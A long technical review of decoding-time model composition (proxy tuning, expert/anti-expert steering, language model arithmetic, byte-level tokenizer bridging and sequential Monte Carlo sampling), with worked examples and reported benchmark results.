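
The theory covers a perfectly trained pair, but for real pairs the method depends on finetuning having a similar effect on the logits of different models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Cross-model Control* by finetuning Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B separately on the same 52,000 instructions and comparing how training changed each model's log probabilities on the same answer. The tokens whose log probabilities rose most in one model tended to rise most in the others, even though Mistral comes from a different developer and has a different vocabulary.

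Their practical test is more persuasive than their plots, which cover a single answer about the northern lights. They trained a tiny model of 110 million weights together with a frozen Llama 2 7B, adding the two models' logits so that the tiny model learned the correction needed to follow instructions. They then added its logits to those of other models it had never trained with. The win rate on an instruction-following test rose from 5.3 to 39.0 percent for Llama 2 13B, from 11.6 to 49.8 for Llama 2 70B and from 6.8 to 33.3 for Mistral. Direct finetuning brought Llama 2 13B to 75.2 and Mistral to 79.9, so the same correction fits several models, but only roughly.

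Reinforcement learning may be especially easy to transfer because it changes few tokens. Ouyang and colleagues ran the base model over 50 solutions generated by the trained 32B model. At more than 95 percent of positions, the base model's top choice matched the trained model's token. Many of the exceptions were words that begin a check or a new approach. Liu and colleagues saw a related pattern in mathematics after instruction tuning. Proxy tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.06 on the right, where it only has to give the result.

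The 95 percent figure needs careful reading because much of any mathematical text is easy to predict, and a single different token can change everything after it. At 5 percent disagreement, a 500-token solution has 25 places where the models differ. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a composed model, which agreed with the directly trained model's text at 96.4 percent of positions, compared with 95.2 percent for the base model. The transfer therefore removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. A composed model can recover most of the accuracy of direct training without producing the same text, which matters when using it to predict how the directly trained model would behave.

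Ouyang and colleagues found that more of the gain carried over when the logit changes at different sizes pointed in more similar directions. The 7B pair recovered 84 percent of the gain in the 14B model but only 63 percent in the 32B model. Apart from GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, the largest model in these studies has 180 billion weights. Some current models have more than a trillion, and it is uncertain how well a small pair would steer them.

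### Where transfer fails

**The small model cannot learn the task.** Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary proxy tuning with their 110-million-weight model, finetuning it alone and subtracting its untuned version. This lowered Llama 2 70B's win rate from 11.6 to 8.6 percent. Training the same small architecture on the same data alongside a capable model had raised the win rate to 49.8 percent. A model this small, trained alone, learns to imitate instruction following badly, and the difference between its two versions transfers that poor imitation to the larger model.

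**The large model has little to add.** For programming, Liu and colleagues used Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with much further training on code. The composed model did worse than Code Llama 7B alone in three of four comparisons. Rearranging the formula suggests a reason:

composed logits = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned)

Under this interpretation, the sum gives the small finetuned model the benefit of the larger model's general pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that this benefit helps little once a model has trained heavily on one domain.

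None of ProxyThinker's three guides improved the 32B model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that depend on knowledge of many subjects. The model's score went from 67.5 to 67.1 with each guide. Direct reinforcement learning did not help on MMMU either, so the transfer reproduced a limit of the training itself. Results were less consistent at 72B, where one guide lowered the MathVision score from 38.1 to 36.2, although it had raised the 32B model's score.

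**The small model that scores higher by itself can be the worse guide for a larger model.** On tests of counting, depth and position in images, Xiao and colleagues compared a 2B model trained on worked answers with one trained by reinforcement learning. The first scored higher by itself, at 61.0 against 58.4. But when each guided a 7B model that scored 62.7 alone, the first left it at 62.5, while the second raised it to 66.3. Training on worked answers does not rule out transfer, since ThinkLogit's main guide was trained that way too. A builder therefore has to test each guide together with the larger model instead of choosing one by its own score.

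**The large model keeps reasoning without making progress.** Zhang and colleagues describe a geometry problem that ThinkLogit set up correctly but could not finish because it missed the one idea that solves it. It repeatedly derived the same condition for over 1,000 tokens of output, then guessed. In a problem about a game played with tokens, it correctly worked out that 21 was a winning position but listed 21 among the losing ones in its summary, so it missed the simple pattern it had almost found. The guide made the large model continue and double-check, but neither model supplied what was needed to solve these problems.

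Long reasoning is also sensitive to when the guidance starts and how strong it is. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues found that guidance from the first token led to repetitive text, so they left the large model unguided for the first 100 tokens. Halving the coefficient lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition to 36.6 percent, below the unguided model's 57.2 percent. Answers at half strength were longer than the unguided model's but shorter than those at full strength, which suggests that the model began long reasoning without completing it. RAST and ProxyThinker worked across a much wider range of coefficients, perhaps because reinforcement learning had changed their guides less.

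### Models with different tokenizers

Adding logits from different models makes sense only if each position in their lists of logits stands for the same token. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so their lists differ in length and order. One model may have a single token for " world" while another splits it into two.

A simple remedy is to pair each token in one vocabulary with the most similar token in the other. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by edit distance, the number of letters that must change to turn one token into the other. With this pairing, their Qwen guide improved models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families on MATH500 by up to 25.9 points. But spelling is an unreliable clue to meaning. Wu and colleagues note that edit distance can match "ultimate" with "estimate", for example. Their own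 method considers only pairs in which one token begins with the other, so it matches "ultimate" with "ultimately".

A more exact solution is to have every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. Predicting bytes gives all the models the same small vocabulary, so their logits can be added.

Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a given byte gives the wrong probability for that byte whenever the text so far stops in the middle of a token. For example, the model OLMo 2 1B gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor". Its tokenizer always turns " world" into a single token, so " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in training.

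Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, showed how to correct this without retraining. In outline, the program

1. lists every sequence of tokens that the tokenizer could have produced for a text with this beginning, letting the last token run past the end of the text so far;
2. computes the model's probability for each sequence;
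3. groups the sequences by the first byte after the end of the text so far, adds up each group and divides by the total.

For "Hello wor", the list includes "Hello" followed by " world", which counts toward the byte "l", and "Hello" followed by " work", which counts toward "k".

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ByteSampler, a system that does this with less computation. All but the last few tokens of a text are the same in every sequence on the list, so ByteSampler stores them once and keeps a small tree of possible endings. For a 100-character text, this required less than one extra token of computation on average. Generating text is still slower than usual, because each step produces only one byte. The conversion has almost no effect on accuracy. OLMo 2 1B needed 0.87 bits per character to encode English text, compared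 with 0.85 originally and 6.94 without a correction for the problem.

Hayase and colleagues then used ByteSampler for proxy tuning across model families. They added the difference between the outputs of the instruction-tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B to the outputs of base Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
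| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The composed model beat the better of its parts by 21 points in mathematics, but only matched a model an eighth of the size in instruction following. The knowledge score exaggerates the small pair's contribution, because untuned Llama's 27.8 is barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. Llama probably had the information to answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers in the required form. Answering in the required form is the kind of behavior that a small pair can transfer.

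## Strengthening or suppressing a trait with expert and anti-expert models

Proxy tuning transfers everything that a small model learned in finetuning. To transfer a single trait instead, a builder can subtract two models that differ mainly in that trait. In DEXPERTS, Liu and colleagues scaled the difference between the expert and the anti-expert by a coefficient, alpha:

composed logits = base + alpha × (expert − anti-expert)

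The rule multiplies each token's base probability by (expert / anti-expert)^alpha before rescaling. A larger alpha strengthens the trait, and a negative one reverses it. If the expert and anti-expert were both finetuned from the base model, the rule is the product formula with a coefficient of alpha on the expert and −alpha on the anti-expert.

### Early results with GPT-2

For toxicity, Liu and colleagues finetuned copies of GPT-2 Large on human-labeled internet comments, training the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic comments and the expert on 1.4 million harmless ones. They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0 percent of prompts with plain GPT-2 and 12.8 percent with an alpha of 2.

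Steering raised the text's perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, and a higher value usually means the text is less fluent. Human raters, however, judged the steered text as fluent as the original.

| | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Base and anti-expert, no expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
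| Base, expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The table shows why the expert is worth training, even though it hardly reduces toxicity on its own. Both finetuned models learned to write like internet commenters, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that style. Without the expert, the subtraction pushes the text away from every feature that distinguishes the toxic comments from ordinary web text, including the harmless ones.

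For sentiment, each expert learned from fewer than 5,000 movie reviews. With an alpha of 3.2, the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts rose from 50 to 94 percent, and with −3.2 it fell to 4 percent. Prompts that had always led GPT-2 to negative text were harder to steer. With both models, 36 percent of their continuations were positive, but with only a negative anti-expert at an alpha of 2, just 4 percent were, which suggests that steering away from negative text is a poor substitute for steering toward positive text.

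Liu and colleagues tried alpha values from −3.4 to 3.4 and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment control and fluency. They chose 3.2, which raised perplexity from 29 to 46, because beyond that point further losses of fluency brought smaller gains in sentiment control.

### Why subtraction is riskier than addition

When logits are only added, any model can rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits divides by its probability, so a tiny probability can produce a huge score. As with division by the reference, a token that is rare in every model can get the highest combined score if the anti-expert's probability is by far the smallest. The ratio is the same whether the anti-expert's probability is low because the token is polite or because it is gibberish.

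Here is an invented case with one kind word, one rude word and one nonsense token.

| | Kind | Rude | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Anti-expert | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0000001 |
| Expert divided by anti-expert | 2.67 | 0.29 | 1,000 |
| Composed, alpha = 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Composed, alpha = 2 | 0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.96 |
| Composed, alpha = 2, with a cutoff | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

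None of the individual models produces the nonsense token more than once in 10,000 draws, but the composed model produces it 96 percent of the time at an alpha of 2.

Real models can produce ratios much larger than 1,000. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a small model's log probabilities from a large model's to avoid faults that are more common in small models, such as repetition. In one of their examples, the large model gave "1961", a correct next token, a probability of 0.1. It gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. Because of this ratio of about 37,500, "NetMessage" received the highest score of any token.

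Their remedy is a plausibility cutoff, which discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In the invented example, the base model's highest probability is 0.60, so the cutoff is 0.06 and the nonsense token is removed before the subtraction can inflate its score. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000, and a score for similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

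DEXPERTS uses a similar safeguard, keeping just enough of the base model's most likely tokens to cover 90 percent of the probability. Newer methods that subtract logits still commonly use cutoffs. Examples include *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a model's outputs under a positive and a negative prompt, and *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts later and earlier passes through a model that reuses its layers.

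A cutoff can also cancel the anti-expert's effect. If the base model gives one token a probability above about 91 percent, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so only one candidate remains. Li and colleagues wanted this for easy cases, such as completing "unic" as "unicorn", where both models are almost certain and the subtraction isn't useful. But if the near-certain token is a slur, the anti-expert can't prevent it. A builder who relies on an anti-expert for safety should test prompts on which the base model is confidently harmful.

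Discarding unlikely tokens improves text by itself, so the cutoff can produce gains that a builder might credit to the subtraction. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that describe images, in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The methods they examined try to stop a model from mentioning objects that aren't there by subtracting the logits it gives for a degraded input, such as a noisy image. On a score for such invented objects, where lower is better, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 31.2 with ordinary sampling, 28.8 with one of these methods and 23.5 with the cutoff alone. Always taking the most likely token did best, at 22.8.

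This doesn't undermine the toxicity result, because Liu and colleagues applied the same 90 percent rule to plain GPT-2, and their anti-expert was a model trained on toxic text rather than a degraded copy. It does mean a fair test of any subtraction should include a run with only the cutoff.

### Formulas over several models

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, generalized these rules into formulas that can mix any number of models and classifiers. The composed model is the distribution that minimizes the sum of KL divergences from itself to the components, each weighted by the component's coefficient. The solution adds the components' log probabilities, each multiplied by its coefficient, and divides the total by the sum of the coefficients, which must be positive.

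Dividing by the sum of the coefficients is easy to overlook when comparing coefficients between papers. It changes nothing in DEXPERTS, where the coefficients 1, alpha and −alpha sum to 1. But the coefficients in "model − 0.6 × toxic model" sum to 0.4, so the division gives 2.5 × model − 1.5 × toxic model, which is DEXPERTS without an expert at an alpha of 1.5.

To use a classifier in a formula, the program appends a candidate token to the text and takes the log of the classifier's probability that the resulting text has the trait. Running the classifier for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so the program scores only the most likely tokens and approximates the rest.

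The union operator takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the result. When added, it lets through tokens that either model favors. It is more useful when subtracted, as in

model − 0.6 × union(model, toxic model)

If the toxic model's probability for a token is no higher than the ordinary model's, the union equals the ordinary model's probability. The formula then leaves 0.4 times the original log probability, and dividing by 0.4 restores it. The formula therefore pushes down only tokens that are more probable under the toxic model than under the ordinary one, and no token gains from being improbable under the toxic model. With the base and anti-expert from the invented case, plain subtraction at 0.6 gives the nonsense token 63 percent, while the union formula gives it about 0.01 percent, so the union formula doesn't need the cutoff that plain subtraction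 requires to remove such tokens.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. For Pythia-12b, plain subtraction cut the average toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The union with a coefficient of 0.96 cut toxicity to 0.170 without raising perplexity, and adding a small classifier term lowered toxicity to 0.148. For Llama 2 13B, the union had only a slight advantage. Its toxicity score was 0.201, compared with 0.208 for plain subtraction, and GPT-4 preferred the union's replies in 40 percent of cases and plain subtraction's in 38 percent.

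### How finely the coefficient controls the trait

The same paper has the main early evidence that adjusting a coefficient gives fine control over a trait. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote two formulas for a chat model, each with three adjustable coefficients, and varied one coefficient at a time while holding the others at 1. At each setting, the composed model answered 1,000 everyday tasks. They used automatic classifiers to score the answers for positive sentiment, formality, and sports or educational content, and measured simplicity by average word length.

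Each trait increased smoothly with its coefficient, and almost linearly for every trait except sports. The sports formula subtracted the ordinary assistant as the sports coefficient rose, and the formula's effect stayed small until that coefficient passed the sum of all the coefficients. Beyond that point, the answers contained more about sports than directly prompted answers did.

The most extreme settings were −1 for happiness, simplicity and formality, 6 for sports and 12 for the educational classifier. After division by the sum, the settings ranged from −1 to 2 for the models and reached 4 for the classifier. Perplexity never exceeded 6.2, compared with a maximum of 4.8 for the prompted models alone. Fluency dropped noticeably only at the classifier's highest settings, where made-up words occasionally replaced real ones.

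This is good evidence for a predictable response within that range, but it covers a narrow set of cases. The components were one model under different system prompts, such as "You are a happy assistant", so they differed less than separately finetuned models might. The traits were also tones or topics that a classifier can easily detect. Because the program divides by the sum of the coefficients, raising one weakens the others. Raising happiness from 1 to 4 in the first formula halves simplicity's share, from a third to a sixth. A builder who wants to change one trait and keep the rest fixed therefore has to measure all of them.

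### Removing knowledge of later events

Investors often test a forecasting method on past data. A language model spoils such a test if its training data included what happened next, a problem known as look-ahead bias. Retraining a large model on older text alone is usually too expensive, so Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, used an anti-expert that knows the later events:

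composed logits = large model + alpha × (retain model − forget model)

From 294 large US mergers, the researchers selected 41 that Gemma 3 27B could usually recall and the 4B version usually could not. They divided these into two sets and finetuned a separate 4B model on questions and answers about each, producing a forget model and a retain model. They then asked the composed model which companies each buyer might acquire, as if it were the end of the year before the deal. It named the real targets significantly less often. At an alpha of 2, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.9 to 77.6. A variant that bans the 250 tokens the forget model favors most over the retain model scored 75.1.

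The result shows that a small pair can suppress specific facts in a model almost seven times its size. But a valid financial test also requires someone to list all the facts to suppress, and 41 mergers are a tiny part of what happened after any date. Merchant and Levy also chose deals that the small model had not learned, because finetuning on facts it had already learned would change its logits less.

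Suppression can also go too far. A model trained without any information about a merger would sometimes guess the target correctly, but a strong anti-expert may push the probability of the right answer below that baseline and make the forecasts look worse than they should. The ideal comparison is with a model retrained without the facts. Merchant and Levy had such a model for a separate benchmark of news articles, where they chose the coefficient that most closely matched it, but they didn't have one for the mergers.

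They also found that the method is sensitive to how answers are formatted. After "1." in a list, one small model may predict a company's name and the other its stock symbol, so the difference in their logits reflects formatting instead of knowledge.

### Steering protein models away from toxins

Protein language models generate chains of amino acids the way other language models generate text. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) finetuned one, ProGen2, on proteins from four animal groups that include venomous species. A classifier judged almost none of the original model's sequences toxic, but it flagged 10 to 65 percent of those from the finetuned versions, though the training did not aim for toxicity.

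To counter this, they trained each version further on toxic proteins from its group and used the result as an anti-expert:

composed logits = group model + alpha × (group model − toxic model)

There is no separate expert, but the group model has already learned the same kind of protein, so the subtraction mostly isolates toxicity. For each group, the next table gives the results at the alpha with the lowest predicted toxicity. The last column is the average change in a 100-point score for how confidently a program can predict the protein's folded shape.

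| Animal group | Alpha | Fall in toxic share (percentage points) | Change in folding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastropods (snails and slugs) | 1.0 | 29.9 | +0.1 |
| Lepidosaurs (lizards and snakes) | 0.8 | 13.5 | −7.0 |
| Arachnids | 0.7 | 11.0 | −1.6 |
| Arthropods | 1.0 | 8.0 | +1.6 |

A protein can register as less toxic just because it is broken, and the folding score helps detect this. Fernández Burda and colleagues also tried adding a "toxicity direction" to the model's internal activations, and removing it. These changes should have opposite effects if the direction controls toxicity, but both lowered predicted toxicity and made the proteins less natural. Subtracting logits largely avoided this damage, except in lepidosaurs, where the folding score fell further as alpha rose.

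No laboratory tested the proteins, so the figures show only that one classifier flagged fewer of them. Choosing the alpha that gave the lowest toxicity in the same experiment also makes the reductions look somewhat larger than they would in a new test.

The method requires the developer to build and keep a model that is good at designing toxins, so Fernández Burda and colleagues withheld theirs. Reversing the sign of alpha would amplify the toxic finetuning instead. Auditors amplify finetuning in this way to expose what it has taught a model.

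## Sampling text from the combined distribution

The product formula matches training on a weighted sum of rewards only when it is applied to the models' probabilities for whole texts. This is sequence-level composition, and it rescales the product once, over all possible texts. The methods described so far use token-level composition, which applies the formula one token at a time and rescales at every step. The two usually produce different distributions, even with the same models and coefficients.

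### Why the two differ

Suppose two models, A and B, write texts of two tokens. In both models, the first token is X or Y, each with probability 0.5, and the second is 1 or 2. After X, model A gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1, while model B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After Y, both models give each token 0.5. Both coefficients in the combination are 1.

| Text | Model A | Model B | A × B | Sequence-level | Token-level |
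|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| X2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Y1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Y2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Sequence-level composition starts with X only about 26 percent of the time, because no text that starts with X is likely under both models. Token-level composition starts with X half the time, because it picks the first token before the models' predictions differ. Rescaling at the next token then removes the effect of that difference. The products of the models' probabilities are 0.09 and 0.09 after X, and 0.25 and 0.25 after Y, but both pairs are rescaled to 0.5 and 0.5.

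What the rescaling throws away is the sum of the products, here named the step total. It is 0.18 after X and 0.5 after Y. Token-level composition divides each text's product by the step totals along that text's own path, while sequence-level composition divides every text's product by the same number. Therefore

sequence-level probability = token-level probability × (the text's step totals, multiplied together) / constant

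The two distributions agree only if the product of the step totals is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for a single model raised to a power. To choose the first token correctly, the program would have to add up the products over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^2500 texts of 500 tokens.

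The mismatch can be severe when one component gives some texts zero probability. A rule about the finished text works like such a component, because it excludes every text that breaks it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random binary digits and the rule requires exactly one 1. The texts 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. If a program only blocks digits that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, it writes 100 half the time, because it starts with 1 half the time and must then write two 0s.

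Dead ends like this can occur in real text. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a LLaMA model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time led the model to write "infl" and "mortg", which fit the limit but have no natural continuation within it.

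### Sequential Monte Carlo

Lew and colleagues' remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method that writes many texts in parallel and keeps track of the step totals. For a product of models, it works as follows:

1. Start with a number of empty texts, the particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. For each particle, multiply the models' probabilities for every possible next token, using the coefficients as exponents, and add up the products to get the step total.
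3. Rescale the products and draw the particle's next token from them, as in token-level composition.
4. Multiply the particle's weight by the step total.
5. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample. This means drawing a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to weight, and giving every member of the new set the same weight. Heavy particles get copied and light ones tend to disappear.
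6. Repeat from step 2 until every particle has reached its end marker, then output one particle, drawn in proportion to weight.

With 1,000 particles in the X/Y example, the first step total is 0.5 for all of them, so every weight becomes 0.5, and about 500 particles start with X. The second step multiplies the weights of the particles that started with X by 0.18, giving 0.09, and the weights of those that started with Y by 0.5, giving 0.25. The X particles then have a total weight of 45 and the Y particles 125, so X has 45/170 of the weight, or 26 percent, which is the correct share under the combined distribution.

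Programs usually resample when the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls too low. Here it is about 819. Chan and colleagues set the threshold at 90 percent of the number of particles, so with their setting the program would resample now and end up with about 265 X particles and 735 Y particles.

The result is exact only with infinitely many particles. With one particle, there are no other weights to compare, so the method reduces to token-level composition and outputs X half the time. With two particles, it outputs X 38 percent of the time, and with ten, 28 percent.

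The program can also draw tokens from another distribution, as long as it adjusts the weights to match. Lew and colleagues describe a version that draws from one model and multiplies the weight by the other model's probability for the token drawn. In the example, model A produces X1 nine times as often as X2, but the two are equally likely under the product, so X1 gets a low weight and X2 a high one. The answer is still correct in the limit, but the program needs more particles when the weights are uneven. Chan and colleagues proved that drawing from the rescaled product, as in step 3, minimizes the variation in the weights at each step.

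A model can also learn the correction in advance. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated robots that had learned separate skills by reinforcement learning. Adding the skills' scores for each action is over-optimistic, because it assumes the robot can collect both skills' future rewards at once. The exact correction depends on how much the skills disagree at all later steps, as measured by the Rényi divergence. With coefficients of one half in the X/Y example, the step total is 0.6 after X and 1 after Y, so the correction lowers the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.375. Hunt and colleagues trained a network to predict the correction, and their method matched or beat the alternatives on every task they tried. But the correction changes with the coefficients and becomes much harder to estimate with more than two skills.

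### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in a real model. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and collected 200 completions that scored well under the token-level product. They scored each completion with both the token-level product and the product of the two whole-text probabilities. For comparison, they measured each completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is".

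The sequence-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the explicit prompt, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relative to the sequence-level product, token-level composition gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a likely next token after either prompt, so token-level composition gives it a high probability at the first step, even though each individual text that begins with it is unlikely.

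The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Chan and colleagues chose the 200 completions for their high token-level scores, which narrows the range of those scores and tends to weaken any correlation with them. The result also comes from a single pair of prompts and a small, old model. Still, a correlation near zero means the token-level scores were almost useless for ranking these completions by how well they fit both prompts.

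### Other ways to combine whole texts

Sequential Monte Carlo isn't limited to products. Chan and colleagues used it for the whole family of generalized means, which score a text y by

score(y) = (w_A × A(y)^t + w_B × B(y)^t)^(1/t)

The weights w_A and w_B sum to 1, and rescaling the scores over all texts gives the combined distribution. The power t determines how the rule treats texts on which the models disagree. The rule is the weighted average at t = 1 and the harmonic mean at t = −1. It approaches the product, with the weights as exponents, as t approaches 0, the minimum as t goes to −∞, and the maximum as t goes to ∞. The distributions given by the minimum and the maximum each minimize the largest divergence from any model. Every other rule's distribution minimizes the weighted sum of divergences from the models, with a different measure of divergence for each rule. For the product,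 that measure is the KL divergence from the combined distribution to each model, as in Dekoninck and colleagues' formulas. For the average, it is the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

Here is the X/Y example with equal weights.

| Rule | t | Score of X1 | Score of Y1 | Texts that start with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Product | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 38% |
| Average | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
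| Maximum | +∞ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 64% |

The product gives 38 percent instead of 26 because each exponent is now one half. Smaller coefficients reduce the penalty for disagreement and bring sequence-level composition closer to token-level composition.

The average has a ceiling that the other rules don't share. A model's expected accuracy on a question is the total probability it gives to correct answers. For the average, that total is

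sum over correct y of (w_A × A(y) + w_B × B(y)) = w_A × (accuracy of A) + w_B × (accuracy of B)

A weighted average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so averaging cannot beat the better model. This limit applies to one answer drawn at random, and a majority vote over many answers could still do better.

The product can exceed this ceiling because of the rescaling. Suppose models A and B both give the correct answer a probability of 0.4. A gives two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The average is right 40 percent of the time, while the product is right 47 percent of the time with exponents of one half and 62 percent with exponents of 1. If both models instead give the remaining 0.6 to the same wrong answer, the product is right 40 percent of the time with exponents of one half and 31 percent with exponents of 1.

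### Results on tasks

Chan and colleagues tested four of these rules with ten particles on 100 questions from each of five tasks. In the main experiments, they combined two prompts for a single model, which was Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Phi-4 14B. The table gives expected accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models. The second column uses the better prompt for each model.

| Task | Better prompt | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
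|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 25.6 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Database queries | 42.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.9 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

The minimum and the product beat the average and the maximum on every task, but they beat the better single prompt less consistently. The product did so in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and never on MMLU. The gain in mathematics comes largely from Phi-4, whose two prompts scored 15.4 and 5.3 alone and 33.1 combined. The separate scores are strangely low for such a capable model, so combining the prompts may have improved the format of its answers more than its arithmetic. Qwen's score on the same test fell from 84.8 to 77.2.

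Most of the improvement came on questions where both prompts had partial success. When one prompt succeeded and the other failed, their distributions had little agreement for the product to reinforce. Chan and colleagues found similar gains when they combined different models under one prompt, which they did byte by byte because the models' tokenizers differ. In these tests, UniTE and GaC, two existing methods that average token probabilities, scored below the mean of the two models' accuracies. However, the models differed widely in accuracy, and such methods are known to perform poorly in that case.

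A gain in accuracy can come from the product itself or from sampling it more faithfully, and Phi-4's results on word sorting separate the two. The token-level product scored 26.2, the same as the better prompt, and sequential Monte Carlo raised this to 28.5. Across the tasks, accuracy for the minimum and the product tended to rise over the first few particles and level off by about ten. With the minimum rule, turning off resampling changed accuracy by less than a point in every case, so at ten particles most of the benefit came from the particle weights.

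The price is computation. On the JSON task, the average times per question were as follows.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 0.33 s | 0.27 s |
| Token-level composition | 1.93 s | 2.19 s |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 s | 4.86 s |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 s | 26.24 s |

Ten particles took only a little over twice as long as token-level composition because the program can process particles in parallel. Working byte by byte raised the time for ten particles to between 76 and 155 seconds.

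### Raising one model to a power

The mismatch occurs even with a single model. Doubling a model's logits squares its probability for each next token, which differs from squaring its probabilities for whole texts. Suppose a model starts with X 60 percent of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with Y 40 percent of the time, followed by the only possible continuation. Squaring token by token raises the share of X to 69 percent, while squaring whole texts lowers it to 18 percent, because each text that starts with X had a probability of only 6 percent.

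*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) argues that the whole-text version suits reasoning because it favors tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Its sampler writes a response in blocks. After adding each block, it repeatedly picks a position in the text so far, rewrites everything after that position, and either keeps the new version or returns to the old one. Karan and Du reported strong gains on reasoning tasks. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution using sequential Monte Carlo, which avoids waiting for one rewrite to finish before starting the next.

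In a later, less encouraging test, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base with a power of 4. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 9.6 percent with ordinary sampling to 13.8 percent, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3 percent. On 90 older problems, accuracy stayed at 10.0 percent. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition doubled to 13.1 percent. Many language models assign high probability to repetitive text, so a sampler that favors likely text can be expected to produce it. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) therefore separates flaws in the target distribution from errors caused by using too few particles, since more particles can fix only the latter.

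### Finetuned copies of one model

The experiments by Chan and colleagues combined prompts or unrelated models, with no reference model to divide by. For finetuned copies of one reference, the division changes the step totals. With two components and coefficients of 1, each total is

sum over tokens of reference × (A / reference) × (B / reference)

Wherever B matches the reference, the step total is the sum of A's probabilities, which is 1. If at most one component differs from the reference at any point, every step total is 1, and token-level composition samples the sequence-level product exactly. The total is above 1 where the components favor the same tokens and below 1 where one favors tokens that the other disfavors.

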